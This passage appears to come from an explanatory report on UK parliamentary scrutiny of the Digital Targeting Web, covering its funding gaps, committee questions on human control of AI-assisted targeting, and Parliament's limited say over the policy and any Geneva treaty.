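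In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web. Martin told the July session that the plan provides £7.5 billion before 2030 and leaves a further £17 billion after that unfunded. When he asked whether the plan says how much will go on sensors, weapons, data or AI, Barrons said it doesn't. He thought this was probably wise, because anyone who claimed to be sure now would be wrong. That is a fair point about technology that changes every few months, but a committee can't check whether the ministry is spending enough on testing and training if nobody has said what the money is for.

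Dhesi said that he was not asking the ministry to publish secrets. Barrons suggested that the committee ask for more detail, and it could do this for human control too. It could ask which steps of an attack the web will carry out by default, how many targets one officer may approve in an hour and what share of deliberately planted errors officers catch in exercises. Asking for the last figure would show whether the ministry has measured it. The ministry might reasonably refuse to publish that figure, since an enemy could use it, but could still show it to the committee in private.

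Parliament has no vote on the policy. Ministers introduced the rule on human involvement in 2022 without legislation, and they could loosen it in the same way. MPs and peers could put a stronger rule into an act of Parliament, but only with the government's support or a rebellion large enough to defeat the government. If the Geneva talks produced a treaty, the government would have to lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons could delay ratification by voting against it. The government would not have to put a non-binding declaration before Parliament.
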